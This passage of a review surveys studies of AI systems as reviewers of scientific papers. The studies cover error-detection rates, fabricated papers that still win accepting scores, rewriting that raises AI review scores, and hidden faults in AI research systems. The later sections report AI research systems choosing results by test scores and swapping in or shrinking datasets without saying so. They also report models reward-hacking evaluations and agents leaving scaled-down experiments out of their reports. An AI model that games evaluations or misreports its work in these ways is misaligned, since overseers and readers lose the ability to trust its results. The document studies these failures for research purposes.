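*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) tested models on a larger set of real errors, using preprints that their authors had withdrawn with a note saying what was wrong. The study used 245 of the 1,225 papers in the WithdrarXiv-Check collection. Each model could report up to five problems, and it scored a hit if two other models agreed that one of them matched the authors' note. o3 again did best, with hits on 48.2% of the papers when it read the PDF and 50.6% when it read the source text.

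The choice of judge greatly affected these numbers. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge, o3 was credited with finding 80.4% of the errors, but when o3 judged itself, the figure was only 50.2%. Gemini sometimes matched two vague descriptions without enough detail to show that they referred to the same equation. The same two judges accepted between 23% and 36% of the reported problems as real, depending on the model, but no human experts checked those verdicts.

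| Test | Errors | What counts as a hit | Best model | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAWS, Xi and colleagues | 713, planted and filtered to be hard | One of ten passages overlaps with the error | GPT-5 | 39.1% |
| SPOT, Son and colleagues | 91, acknowledged by authors | Right place and same error | o3 | 21.1% |
| WithdrarXiv-Check, Zhang and Abernethy | 245 withdrawn papers | One of five problems matches the authors' note, according to two judges | o3 | 48.2% |

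o3 detects 21% of the errors in SPOT and 48% of those in WithdrarXiv-Check, largely because the errors differ. About four-fifths of the withdrawn papers in WithdrarXiv-Check are in mathematics or physics, where many errors are in proofs and formulas. In SPOT, 27 of the 91 errors are duplicated images, and o3 found none of those even in four attempts. SPOT also has a stricter rule for counting an error as found. Detection rates therefore mean little unless readers know which kinds of errors were tested and how the answers were graded.

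### Newer models and more computation

Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested a newer model on SPOT's equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science, a subset of 29 errors in 26 papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, found 16 of the 29 (55.2%) when it read each paper once. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which runs the same model many times, found 26 (89.7%).

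The tool splits a paper into segments, such as its theory or its experiments, and assigns more computation to the harder ones. Separate agents each check one segment, with the whole paper available for context. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch references to papers or theorems that do not exist. The split is meant to stop a model from spending all its effort on one part of a long paper, which can happen when it reads the whole paper several times.

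The model was less likely to accept difficult claims uncritically when it used more computation. In a single reading of a functional analysis paper, it accepted a false statement about certain linear maps. With the extra computation, the tool built a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem.

Jayaram and colleagues print the 55.2% next to o3's earlier 21.1% but warn that the two are not directly comparable. The 21.1% covers all of SPOT, including the duplicated images. On equation and proof errors from all fields, o3 found 62.6% in at least one of four attempts. In a single attempt, it found about 19 of SPOT's 91 errors. Some of those were other kinds of errors, so it must have found fewer than about 19 of the 37 equation and proof errors, or roughly half at most.

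The grading also changed. Son and colleagues required a close match with the listed error, while the Google team accepted any logically equivalent description and had one of its own members check every grade. Accepting equivalent descriptions is reasonable, since people can describe the same error in a proof differently, but it raises the score. SPOT has also been public since 2025, so a newer model may have seen some of the answers in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro is probably better than o3 at finding errors in proofs, but by much less than the difference between 21% and 55%.

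The difference between a single reading and the full tool is more trustworthy, because both used the same model, papers and grader. With the extra computation, the model found ten more of the 29 errors. However, the comparison doesn't count false alarms, and a system that examines a paper more thoroughly has more chances to raise them as well as to find real errors.

When authors tried the tool before submitting to two conferences, one of their most common complaints was that it falsely claimed a proof was wrong. In surveys after the trials, 56% of respondents at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, and 65% at ICML, a machine-learning conference, said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Some respondents, 12% at STOC and 35% at ICML, said it had found a theoretical error that took them more than an hour to fix. The trials used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and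 only 857 authors responded, although the tool had reviewed more than 4,700 submissions.

An author who receives a false alarm loses some time checking it. If a conference or an automated research system rejected papers based on such reports, false alarms would lead it to reject sound work.

### Reviewers that find errors everywhere

A reviewer that objects to every paper catches every unsound one, but it is useless as a filter. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) found models that come close to this. In a follow-up test, Thelwall asked three openly available models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors" in the design or application of their methods. The prompt told them to leave out anything they were unsure about.

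Google's Gemma 3 27B answered yes for 97% to 100% of the articles, depending on the journal. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B did so for 58% to 95%, and DeepSeek R1 70B for 58% to 86% of the articles for which it gave a usable answer. The share depended more on the model than on the journal. Thelwall checked some of the claims by hand in 30 articles. Some were wrong, and others were about trivial matters such as a missing decimal point. Two were plausible but too complex to settle.

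Published papers contain many mistakes, so a high rate of flags doesn't by itself show that a checker is wrong. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published machine-learning papers, and most of its flags appear to be correct. The checker uses one copy of GPT-5 to look for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas, faulty proofs and numbers that contradict each other. Another copy then tries to remove false alarms and marks the mistakes that could change a result or its interpretation.

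The researchers checked 316 flags in 60 of these papers by hand and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. They measured the detection rate by planting 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60%. The two figures come from different papers and mistakes, so they don't describe performance on any single set. Both figures also count mistakes, not papers. Despite the high precision, a filter that rejected every flagged paper would reject 99% of the published papers in this sample.

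To be useful as a filter, the checker would have to recognise which mistakes are serious. People judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes to be potentially serious. The checker marked 76 as potentially serious, including 62 of those 86. It treated the other 24 as minor, and it may also have missed some serious mistakes altogether. This is a fairly good result for a difficult judgement, but the people who made the comparison had also built the checker.

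These results probably differ from Thelwall's for several reasons. GPT-5 is a stronger model, and the second pass was meant to remove false alarms. Bianchi and colleagues also limited the task to verifiable mistakes. They told the checker not to comment on experimental design, which they considered subjective, whereas Thelwall asked about design and method.

### Searching for errors and judging a paper

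Models may be able to find errors but not look for them when they write a review. The contrast between the studies does not establish this, because the tests also used different models, errors and measures.

Dycke and Gurevych favour another explanation, which is that models do well on errors they can spot by recalling facts, such as a wrong version of a standard formula, and badly on errors that require reasoning about whether a conclusion follows. To contrast with their own result, they cite Zhang and Abernethy's detection rate of around 40% for GPT-4o-mini. But that rate is actually for o4-mini, a different model that OpenAI built for reasoning. Better models could therefore explain the gap just as well as easier errors.

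There is some direct evidence that a model's instructions affect how many errors it finds. In 2023, Liu and Shah gave 13 papers with planted errors to GPT-4, which found more of the errors when asked specifically to look for them than when asked for a review, according to Xi and colleagues. The AAAI system's better results on planted weaknesses also support this, though its instructions were not the only difference between it and a plain request for a review. A review form asks about novelty, clarity and significance as well as soundness, so a model can complete it without checking any derivations. That is harder to do when the prompt asks only for errors.

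A better test would give a current model the same flawed papers twice, once with a request for errors and once with an ordinary review form. It would record whether each answer named the flaw and whether the review's verdict changed. FLAWS, SPOT, WithdrarXiv-Check and the Google study assess only the errors a model lists, so even the 89.7% is a detection rate for proof errors and doesn't show how often flawed papers pass review.

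### Which errors get through

Recent models are best at catching errors in proofs and equations, which are usually on the page in full and which a model can check step by step. In the test by Bianchi and colleagues, GPT-5 found 67% of the planted mathematical mistakes and 56% of those in explanatory text, but there were only 90 planted mistakes, so the difference could be due to chance.

Results on images vary too much between models to support a general conclusion. Neither o3 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro found any of SPOT's duplicated images in four attempts. GPT-4.1 found 44% of them, although it was much worse at finding errors in proofs.

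AI reviewers have done worst at catching errors of interpretation, where the results are right but the conclusion goes beyond them. Many of the errors Dycke and Gurevych planted were of this kind, and no reviewer reacted measurably. The underlying models all dated from April 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

There is hardly any evidence on whether AI reviewers notice errors in experimental design or statistics. Only 2 of SPOT's 91 errors concern the set-up of an experiment, and only 4 concern statistics. The Google study left both kinds out of its subset, and Bianchi and colleagues' instructions excluded design. Thelwall asked about design and method but had no confirmed errors to compare the answers with. FLAWS may include some design or statistical errors, since the models that planted its errors could choose any type.

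This gap matters for AI-generated research because much of it consists of machine-learning experiments. In the invented paper from earlier, the author tried twenty settings on the test set and reported the best one. The flaw is in the experiment's design, and the paper contains no false equations or contradictory numbers. A reviewer can catch the flaw only because the author happened to describe the procedure in the methods section.

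## Why do weak papers score well even when their faults are visible?

Weak papers can score well because an AI reviewer's score depends only partly on its criticisms, and also on how the paper presents its work. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI's o3 questioned the integrity of many papers with invented results, but still gave about a third of those an accepting score. In two 2026 experiments, rewriting papers once without adding experiments raised their scores by an average of 0.2 points out of 10 in one and 0.45 in the other.

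### Raising a concern and accepting anyway

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, had GPT-5 write papers about AI research in which all the results were invented. Three OpenAI models from April 2025 (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper, and the paper passed if their average score reached a threshold. The team ran the same reviewers on 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions and set the threshold at 7, because the share of submissions that passed at that score came closest to the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. They also used a looser threshold of 6.67, and estimated that a real paper scoring above it had at least an even chance of acceptance.

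The fabricated papers came in six groups, each with a different style of presentation. Depending on the group, the reviewers accepted 32% to 67% of the papers at the threshold of 7 and 49% to 82% at the looser threshold. Even the least successful group did about as well as real submissions.

The two thresholds are close together. When three reviewers give whole-number scores, the highest possible average below 7 is 6.67. In every group, 15% to 18% of the papers would have met the stricter threshold if one reviewer had scored them one point higher.

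GPT-5 then read the reviews and marked those that raised a concern about the paper's integrity. The ranges below cover the six groups.

| Reviewer | Share of papers on which it raised a concern | Share of those papers that it still scored as acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 26% to 51% | 26% to 52% |
| o4-mini | 2% to 8% | 50% to 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% to 8% | 0% to 75% |

The 100% for o4-mini rests on a handful of papers. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 85 to 88 papers. If the groups were that size, o4-mini raised only about 27 concerns and gave an accepting score after 22 of them. GPT-4.1 raised about 22 concerns and gave an accepting score after about 11. The figures for o3 are more reliable because it raised about 180 concerns. It gave an accepting score after roughly 60 of them, or a third.

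Even that third does not show that o3 ignored its own concerns. If it gave accepting scores to 60% of the papers it did not question, its concerns would be associated with much lower scores, though not low enough to keep out all of the fabricated papers. Some concerns may also have been mild, such as a request for the code, which a reviewer can reasonably make while still recommending acceptance.

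No human reviewers judged the same papers, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better. The AI reviewers are also about a year and a half old. The stricter models of 2026 might accept fewer of these papers, but their scores would not necessarily reflect their concerns any better.

### Asking reviewers to check for fabrication

Jiang and colleagues also used a new prompt to make the reviewers look for fabrication. Along with the usual review, the reviewers had to label each paper "supported" or "fabrication risk" and quote from it as evidence. The team tested this prompt on 50 fabricated papers and 50 real ICLR 2025 submissions.

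| | Ordinary review | Review with integrity check |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer raised a concern | 57% | 86% |
| Accepted at a threshold of 7 | 28% | 44% |
| Accepted at a threshold of 6.67 | 37% | 58% |

The reviewers raised more concerns and also accepted more papers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the concerns had little influence on the scores. That may be right, but the acceptance rates combine real and fabricated papers. The check may have made the reviewers better at separating the two if most of the 16 extra acceptances at the threshold of 7 were real papers, but it made them worse if most were fabricated.

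In the ordinary reviews, reviewers may have questioned real papers more often than fabricated ones, though the sample is small. In the main experiment, at least one reviewer raised a concern about 37% of the fabricated papers on average. In the mixed set, which was half fabricated, the overall rate was 57%. If the fabricated half had the same 37% rate, the rate for real papers must have been about 77%. Even at 52%, the highest rate for any fabricated group, the rate for real papers would be 63%. If reviewers did question real papers more often, many of the concerns in the main experiment were not a response to fabrication.

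o3's labels were somewhat more informative. It labeled 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones a fabrication risk, while the other two models flagged none of the fabricated papers. When the prompt asked for only a label, without a review, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones. Rejecting papers that o3 labeled a fabrication risk could stop many fabricated papers, but it would also turn away many real ones.

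### When praise outweighs criticism

*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between criticism and score in somewhat newer models. It studied presentation-only revision, which rewrites a paper's text but leaves its methods, data and results unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini reviewed the papers over several rounds of revision, and a separate model judged how the praise and criticism changed. In 16% of the rounds that raised a paper's score, the criticism became more severe.

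AI reviewers can also drop criticisms without good reason. One paper tested five methods on two datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it a 3, objecting among other things that two datasets were too few. The revised paper had the same methods, datasets and results but got a 6. The reviewer had dropped three of its six objections and softened the other three.

Criticism and scores are still loosely linked, since the harsher critiques in Guo's experiment with the two Opus versions came with much lower ratings.

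One plausible explanation is that the overall score lets strengths make up for weaknesses. That is reasonable for many faults, since an important result can justify publishing a paper with clumsy writing or a missing comparison. But novelty cannot make up for a fault that removes the evidence for the main claim, such as the misused test set in the earlier example, because the claimed gain may not exist.

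### How much can rewriting raise a score?

Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrite their 60 ICLR 2026 papers in response to an AI review. Across 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewers, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. Because the papers were sampled randomly, lucky and unlucky reviews should mostly cancel out in that average. Each rewrite cost about $0.25. Authors may openly use AI to revise their writing, whereas most conferences forbid hidden instructions to AI reviewers, which can also raise scores.

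*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller average gain in a larger experiment. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced 4,080 rewrites of 120 ICLR 2026 papers, and five AI reviewers scored them. For each of six features of the writing, the models produced two versions of a paper that changed the feature in opposite directions. One direction raised the score by an average of 0.16 points and the other lowered it by 0.14, so rewriting made almost no difference on average. Some of the versions that lost points only presented the same findings more cautiously, so these reviewers may penalise appropriate restraint.

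A rewrite that combined all six favourable changes raised the average score by 0.20 points and the share of scores of 6 or higher by 5 percentage points. Nearly all of this increase came from Opus 4.8's rewrites, which gained 0.38 points, compared with 0.03 for GPT-5.5's. The gain also varied by reviewer. Depending on the review prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored the Opus versions 0.09 to 0.26 points higher than the originals, while three smaller models scored them 0.23 to 0.83 points higher. Larger models may be less affected by such rewrites, but results from two of them are weak evidence.

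Gains look much bigger in studies that repeatedly revise a paper and keep the version the AI reviewer rates highest. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text. Their main test used 80 rejected conference papers, half of them AI-generated. They compared eight reviews of each original with eight of its revised version, and counted a success if the scores rose by a statistically significant amount.

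About 38% of the papers met that standard, counting the best of three types of revision. Those papers gained an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. These averages exclude papers whose revisions failed. If those papers' scores did not change on average, the gain across all papers would be about 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.3 with GPT-5.4 Mini, close to the result from Baumann and colleagues.

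The evidence for journal papers is weaker. Of 20 *Nature Communications* papers, the revision succeeded for four with Gemini 3 Flash and one with GPT-5.4 Mini. One success in 20 is what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% significance level.

Yang and colleagues also kept the versions that reviewers preferred, and report an average gain of 1.21 points. When they applied a single rewrite like that of Baumann and colleagues to some of the same papers, the gain was only 0.25 to 0.33 points. Repeated selection therefore probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Even with repeated rewriting, papers that lacked important experiments levelled off at scores of about 5.0 to 5.5, below the 6 that ICLR's scale treats as marginally acceptable.

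Scores vary from run to run, so some rise without any revision. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for conferences on language processing. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from Alibaba, reviewed each paper and made cosmetic edits in response, for up to ten rounds. Scores ended higher for 36% of the papers and lower for 22%. When the model repeatedly reviewed the unedited papers, scores ended higher for 27% and lower for 28%. The edits added about 9 percentage points to the share of papers whose scores rose, a real but small effect.

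| Study | Papers | Type of revision | Effect on AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | 60 from ICLR | One rewrite of the main text | Average gain of 0.45 |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | 120 from ICLR | One rewrite combining six changes | Average gain of 0.20 |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | 80 rejected conference papers | Abstract only, keeping the best version | 38% gained significantly, by 0.88 or 1.31 on average |
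| Yang and colleagues | Over 500 preprints | Text around fixed evidence, keeping the best version | Average gain of 1.21 |
| Hatzel and colleagues | 984 from ACL Rolling Review | Up to ten rounds of cosmetic edits | 36% rose and 22% fell, against 27% and 28% without edits |

### Do the weakest papers gain most?

In the data from Li, Wang and colleagues, low first scores tended to rise after revision and high ones tended to fall. The table shows the average shift in score for the rewrite that combined all six changes, first by the AI reviewer's original score and then by the average human score.

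| Original score | 1–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers grouped by AI score | +1.42 | +0.51 | +0.19 | −0.88 |
| Papers grouped by human score | +0.28 | +0.23 | +0.10 | +0.20 |

The large changes when papers are grouped by AI score may come mostly from regression to the mean. If a model usually gives a paper a 5 but happens to give it a 3 the first time, it will probably give it a higher score the second time, even if the paper hasn't changed. A group of papers with low first scores will include many that were unlucky, so the group's average score will rise. The average for papers with high first scores will fall for the same reason.

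Two details support this explanation, which Li, Wang and colleagues also raise as a possibility. First, the pattern nearly disappears when human scores define the groups, since luck in the AI's first review doesn't affect human scores. Second, papers with low initial AI scores rose even after revisions in the unfavourable direction. Papers that GPT-5.5 had first scored between 1 and 3 gained an average of 0.4 to 0.5 points after one such revision.

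Other studies suggest that weak papers do gain somewhat more. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that revision succeeded for more than half of the papers the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, with an average gain of at least 1.25 points. It succeeded for less than 30% of borderline papers, with a gain of about 0.75. They used eight reviews per version, so a single unlucky score cannot explain much of the difference.

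Hatzel and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they grouped papers by the human decision and also ran a test without edits. After cosmetic edits, scores rose for 42% of the rejected papers and fell for 19%, compared with 33% and 24% of the accepted papers. Without edits, scores rose for 26% of the rejected papers and fell for 29%.

A gain in scores would do more harm to a filter if it were largest for the weakest papers, because their scores would move closer to those of good papers and no single threshold could fully correct for that. A higher threshold could offset an equal gain for all papers.

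### Did the science stay the same?

The studies differ in how well they ensured that revisions changed only the presentation. Baumann and colleagues controlled this loosely, telling the rewriting model to keep all figures and tables but also to fill gaps identified in the review. A count of the changed words showed mostly stylistic edits, but some revisions added interpretations that the experiments did not support. Part of the 0.45-point gain may therefore come from invented content, and some of the papers may have become less sound.

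Hatzel and colleagues tested a similar prompt without the instructions that invited deeper changes. Scores rose for 31% of the papers and fell for 25%. The difference was not significant at their strict cutoff of 0.001 (p = 0.012), but it would be at the 0.05 cutoff many researchers use. The reviewer was also a different model, and it scored in half-point steps on a five-point scale, which can hide small changes. The result suggests that gains from cosmetic changes alone may be smaller than 0.45 points, but it does not contradict the finding that rewriting can raise scores.

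In their cosmetic test, Hatzel and colleagues allowed only certain kinds of edits, though these included reorganising parts of the paper, and had a second call to the same model check each edit. Li, Wang and colleagues used software to confirm that citations, figure files, code and supported blocks of mathematics stayed the same, and discarded versions that failed. They relied on instructions to the rewriting model to preserve the meaning of the text and the reported values. Yang and colleagues set a stricter rule that the data, tables, figures, equations and proofs could not change.

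Li, Zhang and colleagues edited only the abstract, so the methods and results in the rest of the paper stayed the same, but the paper's claims could change. One of their three types of revision deliberately exaggerated the findings, and only one type included a check that the meaning had not changed. An abstract that claims more than the results support makes a paper less sound, so a careful reviewer should lower the soundness score.

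Soundness scores rose more than presentation scores after successful revisions. Li, Wang and colleagues similarly found that, in most of their tests, changes in the overall score followed changes in the soundness or contribution score more closely than changes in the presentation score. If the reviewers had simply rewarded better writing, the presentation score should have changed most.

A clearer paper can deserve a better score, though, and a clearer explanation may help a reviewer see that a method is sound. Hatzel and colleagues note that the best test would be to have people review both the original and edited versions, but they did not run one. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much of a gain is unearned. The case for calling it unearned is strongest when the revision exaggerates the paper's findings.

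### Telling reviewers to ignore presentation

Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether a strict prompt could make AI reviewers judge only the science. The prompt required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment.

The strict prompt lowered the rewritten papers' average score from 6.30 to 4.93 but left their ranking much the same (the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.86). It did not make the reviewers consistently less sensitive to rewriting. When Opus 4.8 combined all six favourable changes, the average gain was 0.29 points under the standard prompt and 0.46 under the strict one. A conference that accepted every paper above a fixed score would accept fewer papers with the strict prompt, but the rewritten ones would keep their advantage.

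## What can a reviewer not see from the finished paper?

A reviewer who has only the finished paper cannot see which experiments the author left out, whether the author used the data described, or how the author picked the result to report. In a 2025 test of four such faults, a language model that read only the papers did no better than chance at telling faulty projects from clean ones (51% correct). With run logs and code, it got 74% right.

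A reviewer could not have detected the misused test set in the invented image-classification paper if the author had not mentioned it, whereas a false equation is visible in the text. Other faults can be hidden too. If a dataset takes too long to process, an AI research system may replace it with a small one that it generated itself, then write the paper as if it had used the original. Or it may try a method on six datasets, find that it helps on two, and report only those two, in which case every number in the paper could be correct. Human authors do such things too, but an AI research system can run far more variants and choose which to report.

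### Choosing the best of several runs

Suppose an AI research system tries several versions of a method, each with a true accuracy of 91.0%. On a test set of 1,000 images, luck makes the measured accuracy vary with a standard deviation of √(0.91 × 0.09 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. A single version is about as likely to score above 91.0% as below it, but the highest score among several versions will usually be above it.

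If the chance errors in 20 versions' scores are independent, the highest score is on average 1.87 standard deviations, or 1.7 points, too high. In practice, similar versions misclassify many of the same images, so the chance errors in their scores are strongly correlated. A correlation of ρ between the scores multiplies the expected excess by √(1 − ρ), so at a correlation of 0.9 the excess is about 0.5 points.

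| Versions tried | Expected highest score, independent luck | Expected highest score, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 92.1% | 91.3% |
| 20 | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| 100 | 93.3% | 91.7% |

The true accuracy is 91.0% in every row. Even when the versions are very similar, five tries are enough to produce the 0.3-point gain that the invented paper claims. The usual safeguard is to choose a version using separate validation data and then measure only that version on the test set. The chosen version's expected test score is then 91.0%, no matter how many versions the system tried.

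A reader who sees only the winning score cannot correct for this, because the correction depends on how many versions there were and how similar they were. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examines the same problem in public rankings of language models. In one family of closely related models, Yang and Chen measured a correlation of 0.40 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.94 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the example with 20 versions, the excess would be about 1.3 points at the first correlation and 0.4 points at the second.

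*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that selection inflated the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, by 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation. The inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so a benchmark with four times as many tasks would halve it.

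### An invented task for two AI research systems

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether AI research systems commit hidden faults. The systems were Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, which starts without human-written code. Both used their default language models, with one exception. The AI Scientist used OpenAI's o3-mini to write code because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available.

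Luo and colleagues invented a task because familiar datasets would have made the results hard to interpret. The underlying models were trained on much of the web, so a high score might come from memory, and a preference for one dataset might only reflect its popularity. Each item in the task is a sequence of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The research system has to develop an algorithm that learns the rule from labelled examples.

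Because the team generated the data, it knew how hard each dataset was and what accuracy an honest method could reach. It looked for four faults:

- inappropriate benchmark selection, which means testing a method on favourable datasets
- data leakage, which means letting test data influence training
- metric misuse, which means reporting only the measures that make a result look good
- post-hoc selection, which means running several experiments and reporting the one with the best test result.

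### Which faults the systems committed

For the first fault, each system had to choose 4 of 20 datasets of varying difficulty, listed in random order under meaningless names. The list gave the best earlier accuracy on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice.

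The AI Scientist took 47% of its datasets from the easiest fifth of the list, compared with 18% when the team removed the earlier accuracies. Favouring easy datasets was a poor way to choose, but not clearly a self-serving one, because the system chose before running any experiments and a high earlier score is harder to beat.

To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. They ran each system 20 times and found no sign of this.

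Some AI research systems have changed the data they were given without disclosing it in the paper. Agent Laboratory used only part of the dataset in one run and made up its own in another, and neither paper disclosed this. The AI Scientist did one or the other in five runs, and its papers sometimes left this out. Those five runs had reported accuracies of 80.3% to 100%, all above the ceiling for the original test data. When a paper omitted the change, a reader would see a method that beat the previous best result by up to 30 points and could not tell that the two results came from different data. The systems may not have been trying to inflate their scores, since in one run Agent Laboratory logged faster training or prototyping as its reason for the change.

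To test for metric misuse, the team invented two equally valid measures of accuracy, one that gave more weight to sequences with many shapes and one that gave more weight to those with many colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that results looked worse on one measure. A system that picked metrics to make its results look better would report only the other.

Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but the choice of which measures to report was arbitrary. When the shape measure came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not it made the results look better. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used measures of its own choice instead.

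The clearest fault was post-hoc selection. Both systems use a language model to compare finished experiments and choose which one to continue with or report. The team gave this selector five experiments whose training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. The team then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. A selector that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times.

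| Experiment chosen, ranked by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist, original | The AI Scientist, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 trials. After the reversal, The AI Scientist's selector chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores almost half the time. This is strong evidence that it chooses based on test scores, but it does not show how much this inflates the results in its papers. Validation and test scores usually agree much better than in the reversed set, so the typical inflation may be modest, as it is in the table of repeated tries.

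*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30 runs in which AI agents tried to reproduce published machine-learning experiments. In six of them, by the team's own classification, the agent scaled down the experiment, for instance by training for less time, and left this out of its final report.

### Reviewing with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI reviewer could detect the four faults. For each fault, they collected 200 projects by the two systems, half with the fault and half without. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, run logs and code. Both times, it also had the task description and a list of warning signs.

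| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code | Faulty projects flagged, paper alone | Faulty projects flagged, with logs and code | Clean projects flagged, paper alone | Clean projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
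| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

Half of the projects were faulty, so tossing a coin or flagging every project would be right 50% of the time. From the papers alone, Gemini flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the clean ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. Its accuracy was 51.4%, which is indistinguishable from chance because the margin of error for 800 verdicts is about 3.5 points.

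Either the papers lacked the evidence or Gemini overlooked it. For some projects, the papers probably lacked it because of how the flaws were created. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the team inserted them into existing projects. To create data leakage, it changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and changed the logs to match. If the paper stayed the same, as the description suggests, even a perfect reviewer could not have found the fault in it. The 45.5% is therefore a poor measure of Gemini's ability.

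Inserted faults may also be easier to find in the code than natural ones, so the 80% figure for data leakage could be too high. This is less of a concern for the gain on post-hoc selection, because the systems committed that fault on their own. The published figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the logs and how much from the code.

Even with both, Gemini was wrong about roughly a quarter of the projects. It missed about 87 of the 400 faulty ones and flagged 120 of the 400 clean ones. The misses suggest that Gemini overlooked the evidence or did not recognise what it meant. False alarms were most common for benchmark selection, where it flagged 42% of the clean projects. Whether four datasets are a fair choice is partly a matter of judgement, even with a full record of how they were chosen.

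Some of the errors may come from the instructions. To find post-hoc selection, Gemini had to check whether the test score was much higher than the training and validation scores, but a system can pick the best of 20 similar runs without producing such a gap. The published prompt for this fault also ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage. That wording may have lowered the detection rate if the team used it. A 2026 model with better instructions could well exceed 74%.

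Reviewers can miss errors even with the full record of the work, especially when it is long. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which presents an AI research system with built-in audit agents, describes a test in which experimenters altered claims in a report and gave the auditors the full record. One change lowered a reported error rate from 43% to 34%. Only five of nine auditors noticed, because the correct number was buried in the output of a computer notebook rather than shown in the main results table.

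### How often models exploit an evaluation

In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models exploit an evaluation, earning credit without doing what the task was meant to measure. They gave 17 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 38 tasks with a target score. The instructions neither suggested nor forbade exploiting the scoring.

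The models did so in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks, such as analysing an experiment or writing up results, and in 2.9% of runs on narrowly specified tasks, such as speeding up a given computation. Every model did it on at least three tasks. The rate correlated only weakly with scores on a general capability index (0.11), so more capable models were not clearly better or worse.

The team deliberately used tasks with weak scoring, so the 30.5% does not estimate how often AI research systems do this in ordinary work. The tenfold difference between the two groups is more informative, though the groups also differed in ways other than how open-ended they were. A language model judged each run from its full record and the results of automated checks, so some verdicts may be wrong.

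The final submission does not show the steps that led to it. In the 51 runs where the researchers could tell when the behaviour began, the first sign came at a median of 71% of the way through, so the earlier part of such a run may look like an honest attempt. In a separate test where models had permission to exploit the scoring, AI reviewers who saw only the submitted code and scores missed 33 of 505 confirmed cases.

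### Seeing what was done and judging whether it supports the claim

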